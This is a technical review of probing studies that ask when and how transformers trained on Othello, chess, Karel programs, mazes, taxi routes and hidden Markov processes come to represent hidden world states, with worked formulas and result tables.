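The main results of these papers do not include a curve of board-probe accuracy against training step for a standard Othello network. Hazineh and colleagues recorded the loss during training and periodically checked what share of the network's predicted moves were legal in 500 test games, but they ran their board probes only on finished networks. A thesis or replication may contain such a curve.

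The scores at the start and end of the run show that training creates a board representation that random weights lack. They don't show when it forms or whether it forms suddenly. Those two scores would be the same whether the score climbed steadily, peaked early and slipped back, or stayed near 72% for most of the run and then jumped.

Other training runs give a rough idea of how early a researcher would have to look. Chawla and colleagues trained each single-game network for 250 passes through 20 million games, and report that training converged well before the end. At 4,096 games per step, one pass takes about 4,900 steps. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a smaller Othello network on a single pass through 5.12 million games, about a quarter as many as in one pass of the Chawla runs. Probes could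 already read a board from it. The networks differ in size and learning rate, so the comparison is loose, but a study that saved one checkpoint per pass might well find the board in its first checkpoint.

The missing curve of probe accuracy over training cannot be inferred from legal-move accuracy. The smallest network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of deeper ones. When the researchers changed the board encoded in a one-layer network's activations, its predictions did not change to match, but a network with four layers and one head did respond. An early rise in legal-move accuracy could therefore come from shortcuts that make little use of the encoded board.

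Shortcuts may also matter in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about the 30th move, the predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the board readings. They suggest that late in the game, when few squares remain empty, the network may use simpler rules that don't need the whole board.

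### Depth in the network and time in training

The features in the finished Othello network are partially ordered across layers, not training time. Occupancy is readable after the first layer's attention heads, the distinction between *mine* and *yours* takes more layers, and the full board score keeps improving until about the sixth layer.

Nanda and colleagues also probed for discs that the latest move had flipped. They reported an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged squares that were flipped with the share of flipped squares that the probe flagged. F1 suits rare events better than accuracy does, because a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would be right most of the time. The F1 score rose from 74.8 at the first layer they list to 97.1 at the sixth. It can't be compared directly with accuracy on the three-way board labels, so these figures don't show whether the network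 computes flips before or after it computes who owns each disc.

No study has measured the order in which these three features (occupied, mine or yours, just flipped) appear during training. It can't be inferred from their order across layers, because gradient descent changes all the layers at once. Later layers could learn to use a rough version of the board while the first layers are still improving.

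The order of flips and ownership would be particularly informative, because a network could calculate either from the other. Let $a$ be +1 if Black placed a disc and −1 if White did, and let $k$ be the number of times players have flipped it since. Its present colour is

$$\text{colour} = a \times (-1)^k,$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A network that first learned to detect flips could find the colour by counting them. A network that first learned the board could detect flips by comparing it with the position one move earlier. Suppose that White captures a black disc. Before the move, White is the player to move and the disc is *yours*. Afterwards it is white and Black is to move, so it is still *yours*. Discs that were already on the board and did not flip switch between *mine* and *yours*. A probe for just-flipped discs could therefore look for squares labelled *yours* both before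 and after the move.

The finished network appears to use information about flips. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the flipped direction from its activations, its predictions averaged 0.486 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.686 without the intervention. They note that the network cannot update the board once per move, because it has only 8 layers and a game has up to 60 moves. Probing for flips and ownership at the same checkpoints would show which became readable first.

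### The order in which a chess network learned to move

The clearest evidence about the order of learning in a board game comes from a different kind of chess model. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer for 10 million steps on about 525 million positions to predict the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best. The network assigned a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing forced its choice to be legal.

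To see which pieces the network favoured in one puzzle, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the moves starting from each square. At the start of training, the network spread probability almost evenly across the board. Partway through, it concentrated probability on the squares of its own pieces and had learned that one of its pawns could not move. By the end, it strongly favoured one knight. This is only one position, so it doesn't show how consistent the order is.

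The researchers then tested 1,000 familiar puzzles and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar puzzles had positions that arise only after a pawn promotes, such as a board with three white queens. The researchers had removed these positions, about 0.43% of boards, from the training data. The network first learned to rank a legal move highest in familiar positions, then in unfamiliar ones. After that, the total probability it gave to legal moves rose, again in familiar positions first. Most of the change happened in the first million steps, a tenth of the run.

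The researchers describe this as learning to generate one legal move before learning to identify all of them. The measures only partly support that description. A position typically has about 30 legal moves. Suppose the network gives 10% to one legal move and spreads the other 90% evenly over the remaining 1,967 moves. Its top choice is legal, so it gets full marks on the first measure, but its total probability for legal moves is only

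$$0.10 + 29 \times \frac{0.90}{1967} \approx 0.113.$$

The network's top choice can therefore become legal long before most of its probability falls on legal moves, even if the network improves smoothly. A rise in the total probability on legal moves shows that illegal moves are losing probability. It doesn't show that the network has identified every legal move, because a network that put all its probability on a single legal move would score 100%. The lead of familiar positions over unfamiliar ones is easier to interpret, since the researchers used the same measures for both.

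The network was also given the position directly, as a FEN string, a line of text that lists the contents of every square, the side to move and details such as castling rights. The board was therefore not a hidden world state, and the researchers did not probe the network's activations. Their results show the order in which the network learned to apply the rules to a board supplied in its input. Karvonen's networks had to infer each piece's location from the moves, so they might start favouring their own pieces at a different stage of training.

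The FEN string does not mark pinned pieces, which cannot legally move because doing so would expose their king to attack. A probe for pins at successive checkpoints would therefore test for something that the network had to calculate. In the unfamiliar puzzles, 342 positions contained a pinned piece, and the finished network tried to move one in 4 of them. It made no other illegal choices on those puzzles.

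### Why squares that do not affect the next move are represented

The next-token loss rewards the network only for predicting the next move, and some discs don't affect that prediction. For example, if a move would capture discs along two lines, changing the colour of a disc on one line can leave the move legal because of the other. Rofin and colleagues count a disc's colour as useful at a given move if switching it would change the set of legal moves. Their experiments examine why networks also represent discs whose colour is not useful.

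They divide the training signal for the activations at one layer and one position into three parts. The *direct* part comes from the prediction immediately after that position. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions, because attention heads at later positions read the activations at this one. The *shared* part comes from everything that does not pass through these activations. It still affects them, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If $L$ is the loss, then

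$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The last two parts can lead the network to learn features that don't help predict the next token. A square that matters at move 30 may be irrelevant at move 20. If the network calculated the square's colour at move 20, attention heads could use the result later. Weights trained to track the square at move 30 would also run at move 20.

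*Myopic training* removes the pre-cached part. The network still uses activations from earlier positions to make a prediction, but the error in that prediction cannot change how the network computes them. Rofin and colleagues first tried this on a toy task, in which a two-layer network received ten random tokens and then had to output the token that had most often followed "A". To solve the task in the intended way, the first layer has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which is useless for predicting the next random token. Across ten seeds, ordinary networks averaged 99% accuracy on the first output token and myopic ones 76%.

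They then trained an ordinary and a myopic version of a six-layer Othello network for 5,000 steps. The myopic version's training was much less stable, it performed worse, and linear probes read the board from it much less well. This fits the idea that pre-caching helps to build the board representation, but the poor representation could partly reflect generally worse training. In a small language model trained on children's stories, by contrast, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well probes could read parts of speech, so a higher loss doesn't lower probe scores for every feature.

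Their second method leaves training unchanged and estimates how much each part contributed. They train the network once, fit a probe to the finished version, and then repeat the same run from the same starting weights with the same data order. For a probe direction $w$ and activations $r_\theta$, they define the mismatch between the current weights $\theta$ and the final weights $\theta^*$ as

$$R = \tfrac12\left(w\cdot r_\theta - w\cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2.$$

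A part of the update has positive influence if it reduces this mismatch. Suppose that $w\cdot r$ is 0.2 at some step and 1.0 in the finished network, so $R$ is 0.32. If the direct part moved $w\cdot r$ to 0.3, $R$ would fall to 0.245, so its influence would be positive. If the shared part moved $w\cdot r$ to 0.15, $R$ would rise to about 0.361, so its influence would be negative. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence over training.

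| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts are positive, and the shared part is the larger of the two. This is compatible with the damage from myopic training because the two methods measure different things. Myopic training removes pre-caching for a whole run, so the damage includes effects on everything the network learns later, while the influence scores divide up the updates in a run where pre-caching was always available.

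Probes decoded the useful squares more accurately than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues argue that this helps explain why other researchers found Othello-GPT's board representation unreliable when different positions allowed the same next moves.

The Othello experiment used one seed, so the intervals don't measure variation between runs. The influence scores cover only the 16 central squares and every fourth move from the 4th to the 56th. Rofin and colleagues call the results noisy and say they need more experiments to establish how the balance changes during a game. Their probe scores are lower than those from earlier Othello studies, partly because the network is smaller and the scores measure correlation instead of classification accuracy.

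The method could also miss when a feature first forms, because it measures progress towards a direction found in the finished network, and an early representation may have pointed elsewhere. The published Othello scores add up influence over the whole run, so they don't show whether the useful squares became readable first, although the stronger direct signal makes that a reasonable prediction to test.

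*MetaOthello* examines networks trained on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. In another, DelFlank, a move removes trapped discs from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Chawla and colleagues trained each mixed network on 20 million games of each type, with nothing in the input identifying the rules. In the network trained on ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the two games shared most of their board representation. The representations of a square differed more when its contents were more likely to differ under the two sets of rules.

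Tracking two boards was much less useful with DelFlank, because few random DelFlank games stay legal under ordinary Othello rules for long. Of 20 million such games, an estimated 19,500 would still be legal at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one beyond move 12. On sequences that were legal in both games, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%.

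The network could compute more of the DelFlank board than its layer-5 score of 67.1% suggests. When the researchers pushed its activations towards DelFlank at layer 2, that score rose to 77.4%. The *MetaOthello* results come from finished networks trained with a single seed, but they suggest that in checkpoint studies of networks that have learned more than one set of rules, the probe curve may depend on which rules the network is applying to the test games as well as on which boards it can compute.

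## Robot position and program state in a grid-world model

Jin and Rinard probed one network every 4,000 steps of a 76,000-step training run, so their study provides a curve of probe results over training, which the board-game papers lack.

### The task and the probes

The network learned from short programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8×8 grid of obstacles and markers. The programs use five instructions: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Moving into an obstacle has no effect. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

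Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training example lists the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. The examples never include a grid from partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on these examples, starting from random weights, for nearly six passes through the data.

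At each checkpoint, the network received the grids from 10,000 new examples and generated a program for each, always choosing the most probable next instruction. A program counted as correct only if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

For probing, the researchers saved the network's activations before each instruction that it wrote and averaged them over all the layers. This means that the probe curve can't show where in the network the information sits. A simulator supplied the true state after the instruction. The probes predicted the robot's heading, its offset from the starting square, and whether an obstacle stood directly ahead. Jin and Rinard combined the three accuracies into one score:

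$$\text{score} = \left(a_{\text{heading}} \times a_{\text{offset}} \times a_{\text{obstacle}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The activations come from just before the network writes an instruction, but the label describes the state just after, so the probe also has to predict the instruction. Scores for the state before the instruction were one to five points higher.

### Three phases of training

Jin and Rinard divide the run into three phases, which they call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

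| Part of the run | Programs the network wrote | Correct programs | Probe curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | Highly repetitive | About 10% throughout | Noisy |
| 50% to 75% | Rapidly more varied | Rose from 10% to 25% | Fell to its lowest point |
| 75% to 100% | About as varied as before | Rose from 25% to over 90% | Rose steadily |

At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. Over the second half of training, each probe's score rose with the share of correct programs. Linear fits gave R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821 respectively.

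The combined score hides differences among the features. After a program's first instruction, the linear probe was right about the offset 85.0% of the time. However, only one of the five instructions can move the robot, so if the network had used all five equally often, a probe that always answered "no movement" would have been right at least 80% of the time. After the eighth instruction, when the robot could be in many more places, accuracy on the offset was 57.1%. For the heading after the first instruction, the linear probe was right 46.7% of the time and the two-layer probe 89.1%. Jin and Rinard give this breakdown only for the end of training, so it doesn't show which feature the network learned first.

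The breakdown is also evidence against simple recall. The training text shows final grids only after six or more instructions, so it never includes the grid after, say, three instructions of a program. The probes still read those states with above-chance accuracy, which suggests that the network computed them.

### Probing with altered rules

As in Othello, a probe might compute the state itself from activations that record only the starting grid and the instructions. To test this possibility, Jin and Rinard took the programs the network had already generated and ran them in a simulator with different rules. They then trained a new probe to predict the resulting states from the original activations.

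One set of altered rules swaps left and right turns. The other reassigns all five instructions: "turn right" moves the robot forward, "turn left" turns it right, "move" turns it left, and the two marker instructions become turns. Suppose the robot starts facing north on open ground and the program is "turn right, move".

| Rules | After "turn right" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Starting square, facing east | One square east, facing east |
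| Left and right swapped | Starting square, facing west | One square west, facing west |
| All five reassigned | One square north, facing north | One square north, facing west |

If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn to apply the altered rules about as easily as the true ones. If they already held the robot's true state, a probe for the altered rules would have to convert that state into the altered one, which is harder. At the end of training, scores were lower under both sets of altered rules than under the true rules.

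| Probe | True rules | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Swapping left and right lowers probe accuracy only slightly, which is unsurprising. Without obstacles, the swap just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe that can read the true path can easily convert it to the mirrored one. The two-layer probe lost the least accuracy in both cases, probably because it could do more of the conversion itself.

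In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two weaknesses in their own test. First, the network had seen the final grids when it wrote the programs, so its activations contained evidence about the true rules that it had not worked out from the instructions. Second, reassigning all five instructions made the task harder for any probe, because the marker instructions now turned the robot, whereas under the true rules they have no effect on the three features.

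The follow-up therefore used randomly generated programs, replaced the final grids with copies of the starting ones, and permuted only the three movement instructions. By the end of training, all three probes still scored higher under the true rules than under the altered ones. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, the two-layer probe scored about 51% under the true rules, about 15 points more than under the altered rules. For earlier and later states it scored about 58%, but the gap was only 7 points, which is weaker evidence that the network had learned the rules.

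When the follow-up swapped only left and right, the gap was about zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of labels and argue that one positive result from a valid control is enough. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the general claim, but the near-zero gap weakens the left-right result from the first study. When that study blanked out the final grids, the left-right gap for the current state was at most 0.4 points, while the gap for the fully reassigned rules was between 7.0 and 12.5. Much of the original left-right gap may therefore have come from the visible final grids.

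### Evidence for a phase transition

The early probe scores can't support Jin and Rinard's description of the rise as a phase transition, because the probes' data came from whatever programs the network was writing at the time. About 20% of the way through training, the network answered every example with nine "pick up a marker" instructions. A robot following that program never moves, so a probe can always get the offset right. Probes at this stage scored almost as well with left and right turns swapped as with the true rules, which confirms that the high early scores came mostly from the probe. The scores later fell, probably because the programs became more varied, not because the network lost information.

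Changes in the programs may also have inflated the final rise. As training went on, the network wrote programs that were shorter on average than those in the training data, and the offset is easier to read after fewer instructions. The network's final probe scores were lower when the researchers made it follow the original random programs than when it wrote its own, and this gap had grown as its programs became more accurate. Testing every checkpoint on the same programs would make the scores easier to compare.

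The correlations are less informative than they look. They leave out the first half of training, and judging by the published R² and p-values, each regression used only nine checkpoints. Any two quantities that rise together over nine checkpoints will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 9 and their squares have an R² of 0.95. Testing whole programs can also make steady learning look sudden.

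The study describes a single training run. The follow-up uses the same architecture and reports the same final accuracy of 92.4%, so it may have probed the same network and can't be counted as an independent replication. The learning rate also fell steadily towards zero after a short warm-up, so the timing of the final phase may depend on that schedule. Still, the run suggests that the network learned to write varied programs before correct ones, and that the robot's state became easier to read while the network was learning to write correct programs. However, the probe scores rose over several checkpoints, about a quarter of the run, and Jin and Rinard describe the rise as steady.

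### Walls in maze-solving networks

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) also probed networks at several checkpoints. Each prompt listed the open connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by a start and a target, and the network had to write the shortest path. The connections are all in the text, so the maze is less hidden than Karel's robot. To test whether the network had combined them into a single map, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether there was a wall on each side of every square, using only the activations at the token that marks the beginning of the path.

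Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed two networks, one with about 1.2 million parameters trained on mazes without forks, and one with about 9.6 million trained on mazes with forks. Only the larger network formed a map that linear probes could decode clearly, and they did so best after the second layer. Probe accuracy for this network improved most during the periods when its maze-solving improved most sharply. They call this "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the map contributes to the network's performance.

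A network may not need a full map to follow a corridor without forks, which could explain the difference. But the networks also differed in size, and the larger was trained to predict only the path, while the smaller was trained to predict the whole sequence. In a wider sweep, some networks solved mazes well without a readable map, which weakens the link further, although the best networks had one.

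Later maze studies have mostly added evidence about whether networks use internal maps, not about when those maps form. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examined stronger networks, and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises its main result as evidence that transformers build causal world models of mazes. *TACIT* (2026) places the shift from local features to a "world model" at epoch 25, but it infers this from the solutions that its network draws. Without a probe, a change in the drawings can't show when an internal map formed.

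Checkpoint studies of game-playing agents can have the same problem as the Karel study. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probes an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and collects new data from the agent's own play at each checkpoint. This was hard to avoid because the concepts being probed depend on what the agent does. In Karel, a fixed test set is possible because a simulator can label any program.

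### Legal moves, direction and position in a taxi network

The most detailed measurements of a spatial task come from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026), which studied transformers trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride gives an origin, a destination and a series of compass moves, such as "N" or "SW", but doesn't name the intersections along the way, so the network has to infer where the taxi is.

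The researchers trained a 48-layer network on random rides for 300,000 steps and tested twelve checkpoints. To read position, they averaged the activations for each intersection and assigned new activations to the closest average. To test for legal moves, they converted each intersection's average into scores for the possible next moves and checked whether the scores identified exactly the legal ones. They also measured the *goal compass*, a pattern in the activations that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. A random compass would be wrong by 90° on average.

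| Step | Legal moves exactly right (% of intersections) | Compass error | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time (%) | Intersections read correctly at least 50% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 | 77.7° | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 700 | 38.6 | 32.9° | 3.8 | 20.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.8 | 24.6° | 8.8 | 43.5 |
| 3,000 | 98.0 | 20.5° | 21.8 | 80.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 19.4° | 71.1 | 99.6 |
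| 300,000 | 98.8 | 18.3° | 99.6 | 100.0 |

Legal moves and direction became readable before exact position. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the network first groups intersections by their legal moves and then learns to distinguish those within each group. At step 1,500, 87.1% of the intersection averages were closest to the mean of their own legal-move group, although the network could reliably identify few individual intersections.

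The delay between learning legal moves and learning position partly reflects the finer distinctions that position requires, since there are 4,516 intersections but only 104 different sets of legal moves. The size of the delay also depends on the threshold. At step 3,000, about 22% of intersections pass the strict test of position and 80% pass the looser one. It is still plausible that the network learns legal moves first, because they directly determine which tokens can come next, so learning them reduces the loss even before the network represents the taxi's exact position.

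If the researchers had measured every 5% of the run, as Jin and Rinard did, their first checkpoint would have come at step 15,000. By then the legal moves and the compass had almost stopped improving and most intersections were already readable, so the researchers would have seen almost nothing of the order of learning.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network used its position code. They replaced the pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another one and checked whether the network's next move led to the destination from that other intersection. At step 30,000, 95.1% of intersections passed the strict reading test, but this intervention worked in most cases for only 66.7% of them. By the end of training it worked for 88.1%. The network's use of the code, or at least its response to this edit, kept growing long after the position was readable.

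Two tests of whether the network encodes the streets between intersections disagreed late in training. In one, a linear probe predicted the next intersection from the activations and the move, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% at step 30,000 to 82.6% at the end. In the other, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five whose patterns grew most. The success rate fell from 59.3% to 32.2% over the same period. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more. They suggest that the insertion test became less suitable as the network changed how it used earlier positions, because the test supplies only one earlier position while the network normally uses several.

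The network's driving improved as its position could be read more accurately. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 3.3% of its rides stayed on real streets at step 1,500, 48.5% at step 10,000 and 95.0% at the end. However, the curves come from one seed, and the researchers chose the layers by looking at the finished network, so they could have missed an early representation in another layer.

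Beckmann and colleagues compare the formation of these features with driving performance, not with training loss. Loss may be a poor guide to what a network represents, because two networks can reach the same loss with differently organised activations. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers and recurrent networks (which process a sequence one token at a time) to predict the steps of a random walk that had to end at a fixed point. Both reached the lowest possible loss. In the transformers, the first attention layer produced a clear linear code for the walker's position and elapsed time, which later layers converted into a prediction. The recurrent networks had no such separate stage.

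## Belief states in models trained on hidden Markov processes

The starting point and the moves determine where a robot or a taxi is, but the tokens from a hidden Markov process leave the underlying state uncertain, so a network can at best represent a probability for each possible state. Researchers can calculate both the lowest achievable loss and the ideal probabilities after every token, so they can plot the excess loss and the representation's error against the same training steps.

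### The process and the belief update

A hidden Markov process has a fixed set of states. At each step, it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is. Each token $x$ has a table $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and ends the step in state $j$.

An observer sees only the tokens. Let $\eta$ be the observer's belief, written as a row of probabilities, one for each state. After token $x$ the new belief is

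$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The top line adds up, for each state, the probability of every route into it that emits $x$. The bottom line is the sum of those results, so dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1. It is also the probability that the observer gave to $x$ before seeing it, so the same calculation yields both the belief and the ideal prediction. Shai and colleagues start the observer from the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run, and so does *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

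### Two tokens of Mess3

The main example in Shai and colleagues is a process called Mess3, with three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. The chance of staying in state 1 and emitting A is therefore 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. Every other entry is likewise the probability of a move times the probability of a token, so the table for A is the product

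$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tables for B and C instead have the 0.85 in the second and third places on the diagonal, respectively. All three states are equally common in the long run, so the observer starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Suppose that the first token is A. The columns of $T^{(A)}$ add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and multiplying by 1/3 and rescaling gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Now suppose that the second token is B. The first column of $T^{(B)}$ contains 0.9 × 0.075, or 0.0675, and then 0.05 × 0.075, or 0.00375, twice. The top line of the formula for state 1 is therefore

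$$0.85 \times 0.0675 + 0.075 \times 0.00375 + 0.075 \times 0.00375 = 0.0579.$$

For states 2 and 3, it is 0.0967 and 0.0085. The three numbers sum to 0.163, and dividing by that total gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now thinks the process has probably moved to state 2, but still gives more than a third of the probability to state 1.

| Tokens seen | Belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Probability that the next token is A, B, C |
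|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| B, A | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

The sequences AB and BA contain the same tokens but lead to different belief states, so a network that only counted tokens could not predict Mess3 optimally.

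The last column follows from the belief through what *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) calls the emission matrix, a table of how probable each token is from each state. In Mess3 the probability that the next token is A is

$$P(A) = 0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_1,$$

and the formulas for B and C have the same form. Anyone who knows the exact next-token probabilities can run these formulas backwards and recover the belief. This limits what Mess3 can prove. A linear function can read Mess3's beliefs from the output probabilities, so they arguably fail Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for an emergent world model.

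### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the starting belief is at the centre.

After seeing an A, an observer moves to (0.990, 0.005, 0.005) if it was certain of state 1, to (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) if it was certain of state 2, and to (0.374, 0.033, 0.593) if it was certain of state 3. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one with those three corners and about 35% of the area. Tokens B and C produce two more triangles of the same size, shifted towards the other corners. The three overlap slightly near the middles of the sides and leave a gap at the centre. After any token, at least one state has a probability of 0.37 or more, so the observer never returns to the starting belief.

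The same thing happens inside each smaller triangle. The latest token determines which of the three triangles the belief is in, the token before it determines which of three still smaller triangles inside that one, and so on, giving $3^n$ nested triangles after $n$ tokens. If $S$ is the set of beliefs that remain possible after very long sequences and $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$ are the updates for the three tokens, then

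$$S = f_A(S) \cup f_B(S) \cup f_C(S).$$

$S$ is a fractal because each of its parts is a distorted copy of the whole. Three hidden states are enough to generate Mess3, but predicting it optimally over sequences of unlimited length requires infinitely many belief states.

### Finding the triangle in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences, using 64 new sequences at each of a million steps. The network reads at most ten tokens, so the researchers could run all $3^{10}$, or 59,049, inputs of that length. They calculated the ideal belief after every token, fitted a linear regression from the final layer's activations to these beliefs, and plotted the regression's predictions inside the triangle. After training, the points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical predicted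 probability was wrong by about 0.02 or less.

The researchers repeated the procedure at several earlier points in the run to check that training had produced the pattern. The error fell from one stage to the next, and they describe the structure as emerging gradually. They compared only a few stages, so their results can't show whether the error fell smoothly between them.

A second control tested whether regression on 64 numbers could produce the fractal from any set of activations. The researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each activation vector was paired with the belief for another input. The target points still formed the same fractal, but the regression now placed every input near the centre of the triangle. When activations carry no information about the beliefs, the best linear prediction is the average belief, which is close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The researchers also fitted the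 regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The error was similar to that of the full fit, so the regression had not simply memorised its examples.

Neither control measures how much of the belief state a probe could recover from an untrained network, and for Mess3 that amount is large. An untrained transformer keeps the latest token almost intact. A probe given only that token would predict a probability of 0.85 for the matching state and 0.075 for each of the others. On beliefs after two tokens, it would reach an R² of about 0.86, because AA, BB and CC together make up two-thirds of two-token sequences.

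In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues coupled Mess3 to a second hidden process, so that each one's output changed the other's probabilities, and refitted linear probes at every checkpoint. In one of the two arrangements they tested, the untrained network already had an R² of at least 0.83 for the beliefs about both processes. By step 50,000 it was at least 0.998. Training therefore cut the unexplained share from at most 17% to at most 0.2%. This large improvement would be hard to see on a plot of R² from 0 to 1, but it is visible on their logarithmic plot of $1-R^2$. At every point in training, the probes predicted the true current beliefs better than they predicted the beliefs held two tokens earlier or the beliefs of shuffled sequences.

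### Random-random-XOR

The random-random-XOR process is a harder test than Mess3 because it has hidden distinctions that the next-token probabilities don't reveal. It emits two random bits, then their XOR (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), and then starts again. It has five states, and an observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin can pass through 36 different beliefs about the current state.

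After seeing the first bit of a group, an observer who knows where the group starts is certain whether the process is in the state "first bit was 0" or "first bit was 1". The second bit is a fair coin toss in both cases, so the two beliefs give the same next-token prediction. They give different predictions for the third bit once the second is known. If the second bit is 1, the observer expects a 1 next when the first bit was 0 and a 0 when it was 1.

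Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer of a transformer trained on this process, but the regression recovered them from the concatenated activations of all the layers. To test whether the network had merely arranged inputs by their next-token predictions, they compared the distance between the represented positions of every pair of beliefs with the distance between the true beliefs and the distance between the next-token probabilities.

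| Distances compared with those in the network | R², random-random-XOR |
|---|---|
| Between true beliefs | 0.95 |
| Between next-token probabilities | 0.31 |

For Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match, as expected from the emission formula. In the XOR process, the activations contained distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues' explanation is that these distinctions can matter for predicting later tokens, which is similar to the explanation for Othello discs that don't affect the next move.

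That argument is a proof for recurrent networks, which must carry all their information about earlier tokens in one state, but only a hypothesis for transformers, whose attention heads can look back at those tokens. The representation also doesn't have to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the XOR process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the linear encoding that gradient descent found is an empirical result.

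The regression on all layers has more room to fit noise, because it has at least 256 inputs instead of 64 and two symbols allow at most 1,024 ten-token sequences, compared with 59,049 for Mess3. The shuffling and cross-validation that the researchers describe were for Mess3.

A checkpoint study that probed only the final layer of the XOR network could find poor scores throughout training, even if the beliefs had formed early. The choice of layer also matters for Mess3. In an overview of its research, Simplex, the organisation where Shai works, reports that activations just after the first attention layer form a different pattern from the true fractal. An attention head adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token, and the exact update can't be split up that way. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* derives the pattern that this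 restriction allows. Probe error against the exact beliefs would therefore level off above zero just after that layer, even if the layer had learned all it could.

### Excess loss and probe error over ten million steps

Shai and colleagues also plotted regression error against validation loss for both processes, and lower loss went with lower error. The plot shows little about how the two changed over time. Farrugia-Roberts repeated the Mess3 experiment with sixteen networks of about 142,000 parameters, training each for 10 million steps, ten times as many as in the original. At each step where he measured excess loss, he also fitted a linear probe for the beliefs on a separate set of sequences.

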